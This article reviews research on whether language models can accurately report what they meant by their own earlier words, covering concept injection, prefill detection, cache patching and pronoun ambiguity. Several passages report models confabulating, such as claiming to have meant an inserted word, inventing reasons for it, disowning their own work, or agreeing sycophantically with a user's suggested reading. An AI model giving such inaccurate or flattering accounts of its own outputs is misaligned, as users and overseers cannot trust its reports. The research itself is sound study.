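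The post-trained model might be less certain because the prefill clashes with a topic it had stored. But G. and Lindsey found that any unlikely token tends to raise the entropy of the next prediction. They defined the surprise of a token as S = −ln p, and found that the change in entropy roughly follows

ΔH / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

Here, *a* is the strength of the effect. The constant β was near zero on ordinary web text but clearly negative in chat, where a model tends to become more certain even after a token that is no more surprising than expected. In the example, "ball" has a surprise of 1.42, above the entropy of 0.85, so drawing it raises the entropy at the next step. The researchers could also raise the entropy by shifting the model's activations towards those that normally follow a surprising token.

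An off-topic opening may therefore make the model less certain about what comes next just because the opening is improbable. How improbable a word is depends on what the model predicted one position earlier, so an earlier state can modestly influence later text in this way. But the model can become less certain after odd words without being able to report that they were odd.

### A word put in the model's mouth

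Lindsey asked Claude models whether they had meant what they said. In each trial, the user showed the model a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall," and asked which word came to mind. The software then inserted a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply. The user asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models usually answered, correctly, that they had not meant to say the word.

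Lindsey then kept the text the same and changed the model's internal state through concept injection. The vector for "bread" was Claude's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread", minus the average for 100 other words. Adding this vector at the sentence put the model in a state like the one before it talks about bread. Claude Opus 4.1 then became significantly less likely to disown the word, and sometimes said it had meant to write it.

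The experiment used 50 random pairs of a sentence and a word, with various injection strengths and layers. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each answer disowned the word. As a control, Lindsey injected the vector for another random word, to test whether the disturbance alone made the model more likely to accept the inserted word. The vector that matched the inserted word had a larger effect than the random one.

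The timing of the injection also mattered. When Lindsey injected the matching vector only at the user's follow-up question, after the inserted word, the model disowned the word about as often as it did with no injection. Activating the concept while the model answered was therefore not enough to make it accept the word as intended.

Injection worked best in a layer just past the middle of the network. It did not work two-thirds of the way through, the best place in Lindsey's other experiments, so a model may use different mechanisms for different questions about itself. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest effect, and many other Claude models showed a weaker one.

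This is very close to the test for a report, because the answer changed with the earlier state while the visible words stayed the same. Lindsey suggests that the model compares the word in its reply with a stored prediction of what it was going to say.

Yet when Opus 4.1 says it meant to say "bread", it is wrong. The software would have inserted the word even without the injected state, so that state didn't produce it. The answer depends on an earlier state but is wrong about what that state did. In an ordinary conversation, the stored prediction does help produce the word, so the same mechanism would usually give the right answer.

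Opus 4.1 also invented reasons for the word. In one of Lindsey's two published examples, the model gave a plausible explanation and stood by it. In the other, where the word was "bread", the explanation was so strange that the model backed away from it. People in the choice-blindness experiments likewise defended photographs they had turned down. A single answer can thus combine a claim that depends on an earlier state with a reason made up on the spot. If a model tells a user, "I meant the chart, because it overflowed its column," the claim that it meant the chart could be a report of an earlier intention even if the model made up the reason.

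### Replacing the stored request

G. and Lindsey changed the key-value cache itself in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They told the model there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its answer. They asked it to answer one of the open requests, check its answer for signs of this, and end with a verdict. After the model had answered, but before it started checking, they replaced the stored keys and values for the user's request with those for the partner request. This patching left the answer and its cache entries unchanged.

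In one version, the model had chosen its own topic and would normally have said, correctly, that nobody had prefilled its answer. When the researchers patched in the cache entries for "Describe haggis", it said that somebody had. They could cause this error for all eight topics, but not always by patching from the same point. Patching from the first word of the answer onwards, for example, worked for only five.

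In the other version, the answer began with a prefill on a different topic from the request. The researchers used the five topics where the model reliably detected this, giving the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. When they patched in the cache entries for the request that matched the prefill, the probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth, a chemical element.

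G. and Lindsey take this as evidence that the model stores its intended topic at the user's words and checks its answer against it when giving a verdict. They also tested whether the verdict depends on the same surprise signal that raises entropy. They split the patch's effect into a part along the network's directions for surprise and entropy, and a remainder. The first part left the verdict unchanged, and the remainder reproduced the full effect. A model's verdict on odd words in its answer therefore seems to have a different source from its loss of certainty after them.

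### A changed intention or a changed question

Both experiments alter the model's state at the user's words, so the results could be explained without any intention. Suppose Tom misreads "Describe hockey" as "Describe haggis" and then sees a reply about hockey. He will reasonably think something has gone wrong with the reply, even though he knows nothing about what the person replying had in mind. An altered model might likewise be judging the reply against a misread request.

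This explanation is hard to dismiss for the patching experiment. The replaced cache entries include those for the word "haggis", so the model in effect has a different request in its context. An answer about pizza is a strange response to "Describe haggis", while a reader would expect one that starts with "Haggis is", so anyone who saw the altered request would reach the same verdicts as the model.

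G. and Lindsey do not report testing whether the patch changed the model's reading of the request. They could have asked the patched model to repeat the request. If it had answered "Describe haggis", its verdict would look like a reconstruction from altered evidence. They could also have replaced only the entries for words that both requests share, such as "and explain why you find it interesting". That test would still be imperfect, because the states at those words can carry information about "haggis" from earlier in the sentence.

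Lindsey's experiment includes such a check. In a separate prompt with the same kind of injection, the user asked the model to repeat the sentence, and only an exact copy counted. At moderate strengths and in some layers, Opus 4.1 could copy the sentence and also name the injected word when asked what it was thinking about. So the injection had not simply overwritten the sentence with one about bread.

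But a model can copy a sentence without relying on what it means. Lindsey suggests that early layers may retrieve the text for copying while later layers retrieve the "thought". A model could therefore repeat "The painting hung crookedly on the wall" perfectly while its middle layers represented the painting as a picture of bread. "Bread" would then be a natural word to come to mind, and the model could accept it by working out afresh what it would say in response to such a sentence, without consulting any stored prediction. The timing control can't exclude this, because the injection would also have to occur at the sentence, not at the later question, to make the model misread it.

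A better test would keep the injection but attribute the word to someone else. The user could say that a friend had read the same sentence and answered "bread", and ask whether the friend had probably meant it. If the model accepted the friend's word just as readily as its own, the injection must have changed how it read the sentence. If the injection made the model more willing to accept its own word but not the friend's, it would be much more likely that the model was consulting what it had been about to say.

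Until someone runs this comparison, Lindsey's result is reasonable evidence that models can consult a stored prediction, and the patching result is weak evidence for a stored intention. Both results show that a model's claims about its own earlier text can depend on internal states that a reader can't see.

### Disowning text because of how it reads

Models can also recognise inserted text from the text itself. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, wrote 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. For each model, they kept the questions it answered the same way across seven wordings of the question. They then inserted text in favour of the other option and asked the model whether any of its earlier words had come from someone else.

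Claude Opus 4.5 detected 35% of these insertions when the researchers had tampered with its reasoning, its best result, and 9% when they had made up a complete earlier turn, its worst. With more helpful instructions, it detected 95% of the changes to its reasoning. It never misidentified its own text as inserted. If a developer wrote the advice about the slide, that advice is a made-up earlier turn, and Opus 4.5 would usually have mistaken such a turn for its own output.

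Style strongly affected whether models noticed text inserted into their reasoning. Claude models noticed more insertions after a different model had rephrased the text, and models noticed fewer when the text imitated their own writing. In a separate test with programming transcripts, Opus 4.5 pointed to hidden formatting tags that the researchers' software had added by accident. Its successor, Opus 4.6, disowned most of its own successful work. An observer who knew a model's habits could use the same stylistic clues, so disowning a turn doesn't prove that the model consulted an earlier state. Wang and colleagues studied only what models said and did, so they can't rule out that stored predictions also played a part.

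A model can also claim to have written something and then act inconsistently with it. In 28% of trials with a made-up earlier turn, Opus 4.5 accepted the turn as its own but returned to its usual preference in the next answer. Similarly, a model could accept a developer's sentence about the slide as its own, say that "it" meant the chart, and then narrow the table.

### Noticing a change and naming it

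Most recent research on introspection in models tests something simpler, whether a model can tell that someone has altered its activations. In Lindsey's experiment, the user tells the model that a researcher may inject a "thought" and asks whether it detects one and what it is about. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 both noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. None of the standard Claude models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection.

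*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) suggests that an injection might simply make a model more inclined to say yes. Lindsey tested this with 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found that Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *skepticism about introspection in llms* describes a test that avoids the problem. The experimenter injects a concept into one of five sentences, and the model has to say which one. According to the comment, larger models do better. But the model might pick the right sentence because that sentence now reads strangely.

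*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested whether models can distinguish an altered state from altered text. In some trials, the researchers injected nothing but added a line to the prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. When the only options were an injection or no change, Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B often called this an injection. When the researchers added altered text as a third option, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

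These models apparently detected something unusual but could not distinguish whether it was in the text or in their activations. This makes the rival explanation of the prefill experiment more plausible, because a model that can't distinguish the two might treat an injected "bread" as part of the text. Singh and colleagues did not test Claude or repeat the prefill experiment, though, and they don't conclude that their models are incapable of introspection.

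They also argue that real introspection requires a model to be influenced by its earlier state and to represent that state as its own. A report requires only that the answer depend on the state that selected the chart. The model need not have any view of how it arrived at the answer.

The answer does have to get the content right, and models are weakest at this. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 different concepts into two large open-weight models. Qwen3-235B claimed to detect a thought in up to 53.9% of its usable answers, depending on the layer, but it named the right concept no more than 13.9% of the time at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also the most common wrong guess from Llama 3.1 405B.

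Qwen's wrong guesses didn't resemble the injected concepts, as they should have if it had some access to the content. Correct answers also tended to appear later in the reply than wrong ones. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection just before the model answered, it still detected thoughts about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection had been in the middle or later layers. They conclude that the model detects something unusual and then guesses what it was. A continuing injection makes the right word more likely, much as it would if the user had asked for any word at all.

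Lederman and Mahowald also asked the models whether someone had injected a thought into a different model. At many layers, the models answered yes about as often as they did when asked about themselves, which looks more like a habit of agreeing with this kind of question than introspection. At other layers, they answered yes more often about themselves, so the researchers think the effect is real.

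Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that Google's Gemma 3 27B uses largely separate mechanisms to notice an injection and to name it. The ability to notice comes from post-training. Gemma's base model claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection, about as often as in trials with one. In OLMo, a model with public versions from each stage of training, the ability first appeared after the stage that taught it to prefer some answers over others.

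If a model could sense that it had settled on one of the two objects a pronoun might refer to, but then guessed which, it would tell the user no more than a careful reader could. The failure of these models to name an injected concept is therefore a reason to doubt reports like "I meant the chart". But an injected concept could be anything, and concepts like "apple" or "justice" have nothing to do with the conversation. Choosing between two objects that the sentence mentions should be easier.

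*Latent Introspection* comes closer to this kind of choice. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only while it computed the cache for the first exchange. They removed the injection before asking about it, so it could affect the answer only through the cache. With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When they added a document that explained how earlier states can influence later ones and described Lindsey's results, the probability rose to 39.9% after an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

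The researchers also gave the model a list of nine concepts to choose from. With their best prompt, they could tell from one of its last layers that it had correctly identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time. It never identified "cats" or "bread". The final layers weakened this information, so less of it reached the answer.

Lederman and Mahowald object that this shows only that the effects of an injection last, not that the model recognises them. A lasting effect would be enough for a report, as long as it influenced the answer.

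How much of the cached information reaches the answer seems to depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. The document that helped Qwen lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. If a model gives an unhelpful answer about what it meant, the information may still be in its cache, but the user can't know which question would bring it out.

### From a word to a referent

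None of these experiments tested what a word refers to. In Lindsey's experiment, the injected state made a particular word likely. But the word "it" is the same whether it refers to the chart or the table. If a model compared its advice with a stored prediction, the predicted "it" would match the written "it" whether the model's state had favoured the chart, the table or neither.

A planned topic is a little closer to a referent. If the model had settled before writing that the problem was the width of the chart, that plan would be a good reason to say that "it" referred to the chart. But the topic might only have been how to fit the chart and the table on one slide, which includes both objects. The eight open requests don't show that models plan more specifically than this. Rhyme planning is better evidence of specific plans, because it shows that a model can keep one particular word ready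 while writing others. A model might therefore have "chart" ready when writing "it", although the rhyme study didn't test this.

To find out, researchers would have to locate a state at "it", or soon afterwards, that favours one of the two objects. They could then push that state towards the other object without changing any words, and see whether the later clarification changed too. They would also have to show that the state helped produce the sentence and was not just the model's reading of the finished sentence. If pushing it towards the table made the model more likely to continue with something true only of the table, such as "has too many rows", the state would be part of what produced the sentence.

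## How models interpret their own ambiguous wording

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have asked models what an ambiguous word in one of their own earlier replies referred to. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) reports that there is little work even on how models respond when a user corrects a misunderstanding. The closest studies either ask models about pronouns in sentences that someone else wrote, or compare how a model writes about two possible referents with how it interprets a pronoun that could refer to either.

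### Confident answers about open pronouns

*CORRECT-DETECT* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on 1,930 sentences. In about half, the pronoun could easily refer to either of two people, as in "The sister-in-law texted Amanda because she is moving abroad soon." In the others, the wording strongly favours one person, as in "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question."

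When the researchers asked only who was moving abroad, GPT-4o expressed doubt about just 23% of the ambiguous sentences, and Llama expressed doubt about 4%. On the clearer sentences, GPT-4o named the favoured person 88% of the time and Llama 90%. Someone who gets the answer "Amanda" therefore can't tell whether the sentence made the answer clear or the model just picked her.

Prompts that mentioned ambiguity made GPT-4o flag it far too often. With one of them, it flagged 99.6% of the ambiguous sentences but named the right person in only 5% of the clear ones. People flagged 78% of the ambiguous sentences and got 77% of the clear ones right. Such prompts often had little effect on Llama, which flagged a quarter of the ambiguous sentences or fewer with three of the five. The prompt that raised this to 75% cut its accuracy on the clear ones to 43%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 showed the same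 trade-off. With its better prompt for spotting ambiguity, it flagged 84% of the ambiguous sentences and got 36% of the clear ones right.

The researchers also had each model rate every sentence three times on a five-point scale, from "definitely" one person to "definitely" the other. GPT-4o repeated its rating on 43% of the clear sentences and 40% of the ambiguous ones. Agreement between people fell much further, from 22% to 9%. Comparing different people with reruns of one model is a bit unfair, but GPT-4o was almost as consistent when the sentence left the referent open. A model that always gives the same answer about its own "it" may therefore do so even when its sentence didn't settle what "it" referred to.

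In *It Depends* (Ellinger and Groh, 2025), the ambiguous pronoun comes from the user. For example, the conversation mentions a helicopter, an owl and a drum, and then the user asks, "Why can it fly?" "It" could mean the helicopter or the owl. Across five models and five languages, 78% of replies to such questions gave an answer without hedging or asking which one the user meant. Some of these replies covered both possibilities, and others picked one. When the user also asked for simple language, the figure rose to 97%.

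Training can change this habit. After Ellinger and Groh trained a small Llama model on 1,388 pairs of better and worse replies, the share of its replies that covered both candidates, hedged or asked for clarification rose from 13% to 96%. So whether a model says "I meant the chart" or "it could have been either" may depend more on how its developer trained it than on what happened when it wrote the sentence.

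### Writing one way and reading another

If a model always read pronouns the way it wrote them, its answers would look the same whether it consulted its earlier state or reread the text. These two processes are easier to distinguish when the model reads a pronoun differently from how it wrote it. Suppose that in some conversations a model tends to write "it" to mean the table, but takes "it" to mean the chart when shown the finished sentence. If the model then says "I meant the chart", its answer matches its habit as a reader, which suggests that it reconstructed the meaning from the text. "I meant the table" would be harder to explain as a rereading.

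Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?*, seem to have found such a difference. One of their sentences is "He attached the engine to the boxcar and sent it to London." "It" could mean the engine, the boxcar or the train they now form, and people tend to prefer the train. They used 44 sentences of this kind, each paired with a version in which someone detaches the parts.

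To see what models would write, the researchers stopped the sentence after "sent the". In the "attached" sentences, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B gave words for the whole, such as "train", an average probability of 19%, against 6% for the likelier of the two parts. In the "detached" sentences, it gave the whole 5% and a part 21%. Aya Expanse 8B also favoured the whole after "attached", though less strongly, while Llama 3.1 8B was almost evenly balanced.

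The researchers then asked Qwen and Aya what "it" referred to. Given a list of options, Qwen chose the whole for only 22% of the "attached" sentences and Aya for 37%. Both generally preferred the object that came first in the sentence. When the models had to list the possible referents themselves, they hardly ever mentioned the whole.

This doesn't quite prove that models write one way and read another. Dang and colleagues kept only sentences where the whole was among the 15 most likely next words, which favours the whole in the writing test. More importantly, the train hasn't been mentioned yet, so a writer has to name it, but can refer to the engine as "it". A model could therefore write "sent the train" and read "sent it" as "sent the engine" without being inconsistent.

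Psycholinguists have studied this effect in people. After "John praised Bill", people asked to continue the story often talk about Bill. If the next sentence already starts with "He", they become more likely to talk about John, because writers use pronouns more for the subject of the previous sentence. The calculation is the same as for the story about Maya and Sita:

P(John | he) = P(John) × P(he | John) / P(he)

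Suppose the next sentence is about John 40% of the time and Bill 60%, and writers use "he" in 80% of sentences about John but 30% of those about Bill. The probability that "he" is John is then 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.18), or 64%. A good reader should therefore favour John even though writers mention Bill more often. To test for reconstruction, researchers need to compare what the model writes with what it reads after the same pronoun.

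Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility*, tested four models for this human pattern, using 271 verbs. In earlier research, adding the pronoun made people more likely to choose the subject, by 17 percentage points after verbs like "infuriated" and 35 points after verbs like "praised". Llama 3.3 70B came close, with increases of 21 and 31 points, but only when asked a yes/no question about the subject. Qwen2.5 32B didn't reproduce the pattern with any of the four question formats. The models did worst when they had to continue the story, which is what the people had done. An apparent difference between a model's writing and reading may come from the question format the researchers used.

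Evidence of a mismatch extends beyond pronouns. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) compared 14 models as writers and as judges of the same items. One task used questions that assumed something false. Many models judged replies better than they wrote them, and a correct judgement about an item didn't reliably predict a correct reply to it.

*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, each with and without reasoning, on odd sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." The researchers asked when a speaker called Robin would say this and, separately, what her situation probably was if she did. The answers to the two questions matched fully in only four of the 24 cases. Reasoning made models more likely to accept situations in which they had ruled out Robin saying the sentence. Depending on the model family,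 they accepted 2–34% of these situations without reasoning and 27–58% with it.

Both questions were about Robin, so the experiment didn't test sentences the models had written for their own purposes. But it suggests that asking a model to think carefully about what it meant could make its answer less faithful to how it writes.

### Agreeing with the user's suggestion

Users often suggest an answer by asking questions such as "Did you mean the chart?" If the model simply agrees, its reply gives no information about its earlier state.

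Older models could also be wrong in the other direction. In *To Know or Not To Know?*, Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) tested six models on 49 names, such as "Apple" and "Disney", that can refer to a company or to something else. When a question such as "Provide the date of birth for Disney" implied one meaning, the models chose it 80% of the time. They did better when the implied meaning was the one they tended to choose anyway.

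The researchers then took facts from the models' answers and asked the same models to confirm them, which none did every time. Mistral 7B, the worst, failed to confirm over 30% of its answers for preferred meanings and 60% for the others. GPT-3.5 denied that Walt Disney was born on December 5, 1901, and then gave that as his date of birth. This study comes closest to asking a model what it meant, but its follow-up questions specified "a person Disney", so they tested whether the model would confirm a fact, not whether it could identify which Disney its earlier answer was about.

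*Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023) asked four models to choose a referent for an ambiguous pronoun, then asked whether the pronoun could refer to the other person in the sentence. Three models answered yes in 64%, 82% and 85% of cases, and the fourth in 26%. The models often added that their first choice was still more likely, which is reasonable for an ambiguous sentence.

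The train sentences give clearer evidence that a suggestion can create a reading. When Dang and colleagues asked whether "it" could refer to the train, Qwen and Aya answered yes about 60% of the time, although they had rarely produced that reading on their own. Aya answered yes about as often when the sentence described taking the parts apart. In one such sentence, a worker removed the suspension from the chassis and sent "it" somewhere, and Aya answered that "it" could be the car.

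Still, asking "Can it refer to the train?" is different from asking "Did you mean the train?" A model can truthfully accept two possible readings, but it can't truthfully say that it meant only the chart and also that it meant only the table. Nobody seems to have tested whether models contradict themselves in this way about their own text.

Research on sycophancy, the tendency to agree too readily with users, suggests how a leading question could bias a model's answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that a user's opinion enters the state at the last token of the prompt early on and then biases which answer the model retrieves. A few attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention within a layer, bring the opinion there. Disabling them made the models much less sycophantic and barely affected factual accuracy.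 If "You meant the chart, right?" works the same way, it could bias the answer even when the cache contains good information about the referent.

Neutral yes/no questions can also distort a model's answers. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the yes/no form alone significantly changes models' answers in English, German and Polish. An experimenter should therefore start with an open question and then propose each reading in a separate copy of the conversation.

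### Drawing the object behind a word

Researchers can try to find the referent in a model's hidden states instead of asking the model. Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026), in *The Elephant in the Question*, did this with models that can produce both text and pictures. They took the hidden state at one word, rescaled it, and inserted it in place of "thing" in the request "a photo of a thing". The model's image generator then drew a picture, and three other models judged what it showed.

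One test used 20 words that each have two meanings. A sentence might describe a whiskered seal and then a red wax seal, and the method succeeded only if each occurrence of "seal" produced a picture of the correct meaning. The four main models scored between 12.5 and 15 out of 20, averaged over both orders of the meanings. Pictures generated without using the context would have scored about 6 to 8.

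So for a word like "seal" or "bat", such a picture could often show which sense was active once the word had appeared. This would also work on a model's own replies. In one example, Braun and colleagues told the model Show-o2 to copy an unrelated sentence while thinking about a bicycle. The model's state at the word "the" in its copy produced a picture of a bicycle in all three attempts, but never did when they told the model to think about a rose or didn't tell it to think about anything.

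However, a picture made from the state at "bat" can't show why the model wrote that word, because the software had already picked it using the state one position earlier. The picture shows how the model represented the word afterwards, and that representation can still affect everything the model writes next.

Pronouns were harder. In one pair of texts, a candle and a sandwich are on a table, and then someone either eats "it" or lights "it". Show-o2 drew both referents correctly for 16 of 20 such pairs, SenseNova-U1 for four, and two other models for none. The three models that did worse often named the referent correctly in words, so the information was probably somewhere in the network. The researchers warn that a wrong picture doesn't show that the state lacks that information.

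They then trained these three models so that the state at "it" would produce a picture of the referent. In tests on new texts, success rose from 2–11% to 86–94%. But this training changes the states, so a picture from the trained model can't show what the original model represented when it wrote "it".

"Ate" and "lit" come before "it", but the slide example's "too wide" comes after, so researchers would also have to check the state at "wide". "Table" also has two meanings, so the picture might show a piece of furniture.

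Even a perfect reading of the model's hidden states wouldn't show that the model uses the information in them. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes models that matched an entity with the wrong attribute even though a probe, a small program trained to read hidden states, could find the right match. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), an intervention on hidden states often changed which candidate a model mentioned next while reasoning, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of these cases, compared with 0.3% without the intervention. Similarly, a hidden state could influence the next few words about the slide without affecting a later answer about "it".

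### A test for "I meant the chart"

Researchers could combine these methods on a model whose hidden states they can read and change. The test would have six steps:

1. Get the model to write the ambiguous sentence. The researchers ask for advice about the slide in many conversations and keep the replies in which "it" could be either object. In some conversations the user has complained about the width of the table, in others about the chart, and in the rest about neither. Hidden reasoning is off, so it can't name the referent.
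2. Find out what the model was likely to write next. The researchers copy each conversation just after "it" and let the copies continue. They count the continuations that fit only one object, such as "has too many rows".
3. Look for the referent in the hidden states. They compare the states at "it" and "wide" with those from similar sentences that name the chart or the table.
4. Run a fork test on the finished advice, like the one for Hangman. Many copies get the question "What did 'it' refer to, if anything in particular?" Other copies get "Did you mean the chart?" or "Did you mean the table?"
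5. Show the same conversation to another copy of the model, but say that a colleague wrote the advice, and ask what the colleague meant.
6. Change the earlier state without changing the text. In a conversation that favours the table, the researchers replace the cache entries for "it is too wide" with those from a conversation that favours the chart. Then they ask the open question again.

The figures here are invented. They illustrate possible results from conversations where the model writes about the table but tends to read "it" as the chart. Each figure is the share of results that favour the table as the meaning of "it".

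| Measurement | Report | Reconstruction | No fixed referent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations after "it" | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Hidden states at "wide" | 93% | 93% | 51% |
| Answers about its own "it" | 88% | 25% | 25% |
| Answers about a colleague's "it" | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Answers about its own "it" after patching | 12% | 25% | No earlier choice to replace |

The model says "the chart" three times out of four both under reconstruction and when there was no fixed referent, so a user couldn't tell the two cases apart from its answers. Only the continuations and hidden states show whether it had favoured the table. The researchers would have to check these separately for each conversation, because a 50% average could also come from some conversations that clearly favour the table and others that clearly favour the chart.

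Answers that favour the table don't establish that the model is reporting what it meant, because it could have inferred them by rereading the user's complaint about the table. If patching the state at "it is too wide" changes the answer while that complaint is still there, rereading the words alone can't explain the change. The researchers should also patch the state at "it" while the model is still writing, to check that the continuations switch to the chart too.

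The comparison with a colleague may be less clear-cut than in the table. A copy of the model that thinks a colleague wrote the advice still computes much the same state at "it", so it might also answer "the table" 88% of the time. Equal rates wouldn't rule out that the model is reporting an earlier intention when it explains its own wording. It might use the same mechanism to interpret everyone's pronouns, but the state would have helped to produce the sentence only when the model wrote it.

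The two versions of the question also need to be equally long. Lederman and Mahowald found that, at some layers, a model reported injected thoughts more often when asked about itself than when asked about another model. When they made the question about the model itself as long as the other question, the difference largely disappeared at early layers, and they concluded that length had probably caused it.

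*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) offers a useful method for the patching step. The study swaps internal information between stories to test how a model links characters, objects and the objects' contents. It proposes that the model tracks these items by their order, and shows that changing this information can make the model answer "beer" instead of "coffee". If a model stores the referent of "it" as "the second object", a state copied from a conversation that mentions the table first could point to the wrong object. Researchers should therefore try the patch with the objects in the same order and in reverse.

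If the patch has no effect, the model may have stored its choice elsewhere, perhaps at the user's words, where G. and Lindsey think it stores an intended topic. Patching those words too might change the answer, but, as in their experiment, perhaps only by changing the request the model sees.

Outsiders can run far fewer tests on commercial models because they can't read or patch the hidden states. On recent Claude models, they also can't have copies continue from "it", since Anthropic no longer accepts a prefill at the end of a request. They can still ask many copies the same question and propose each reading separately. This could show whether a model claims to have meant whichever object the user mentions.
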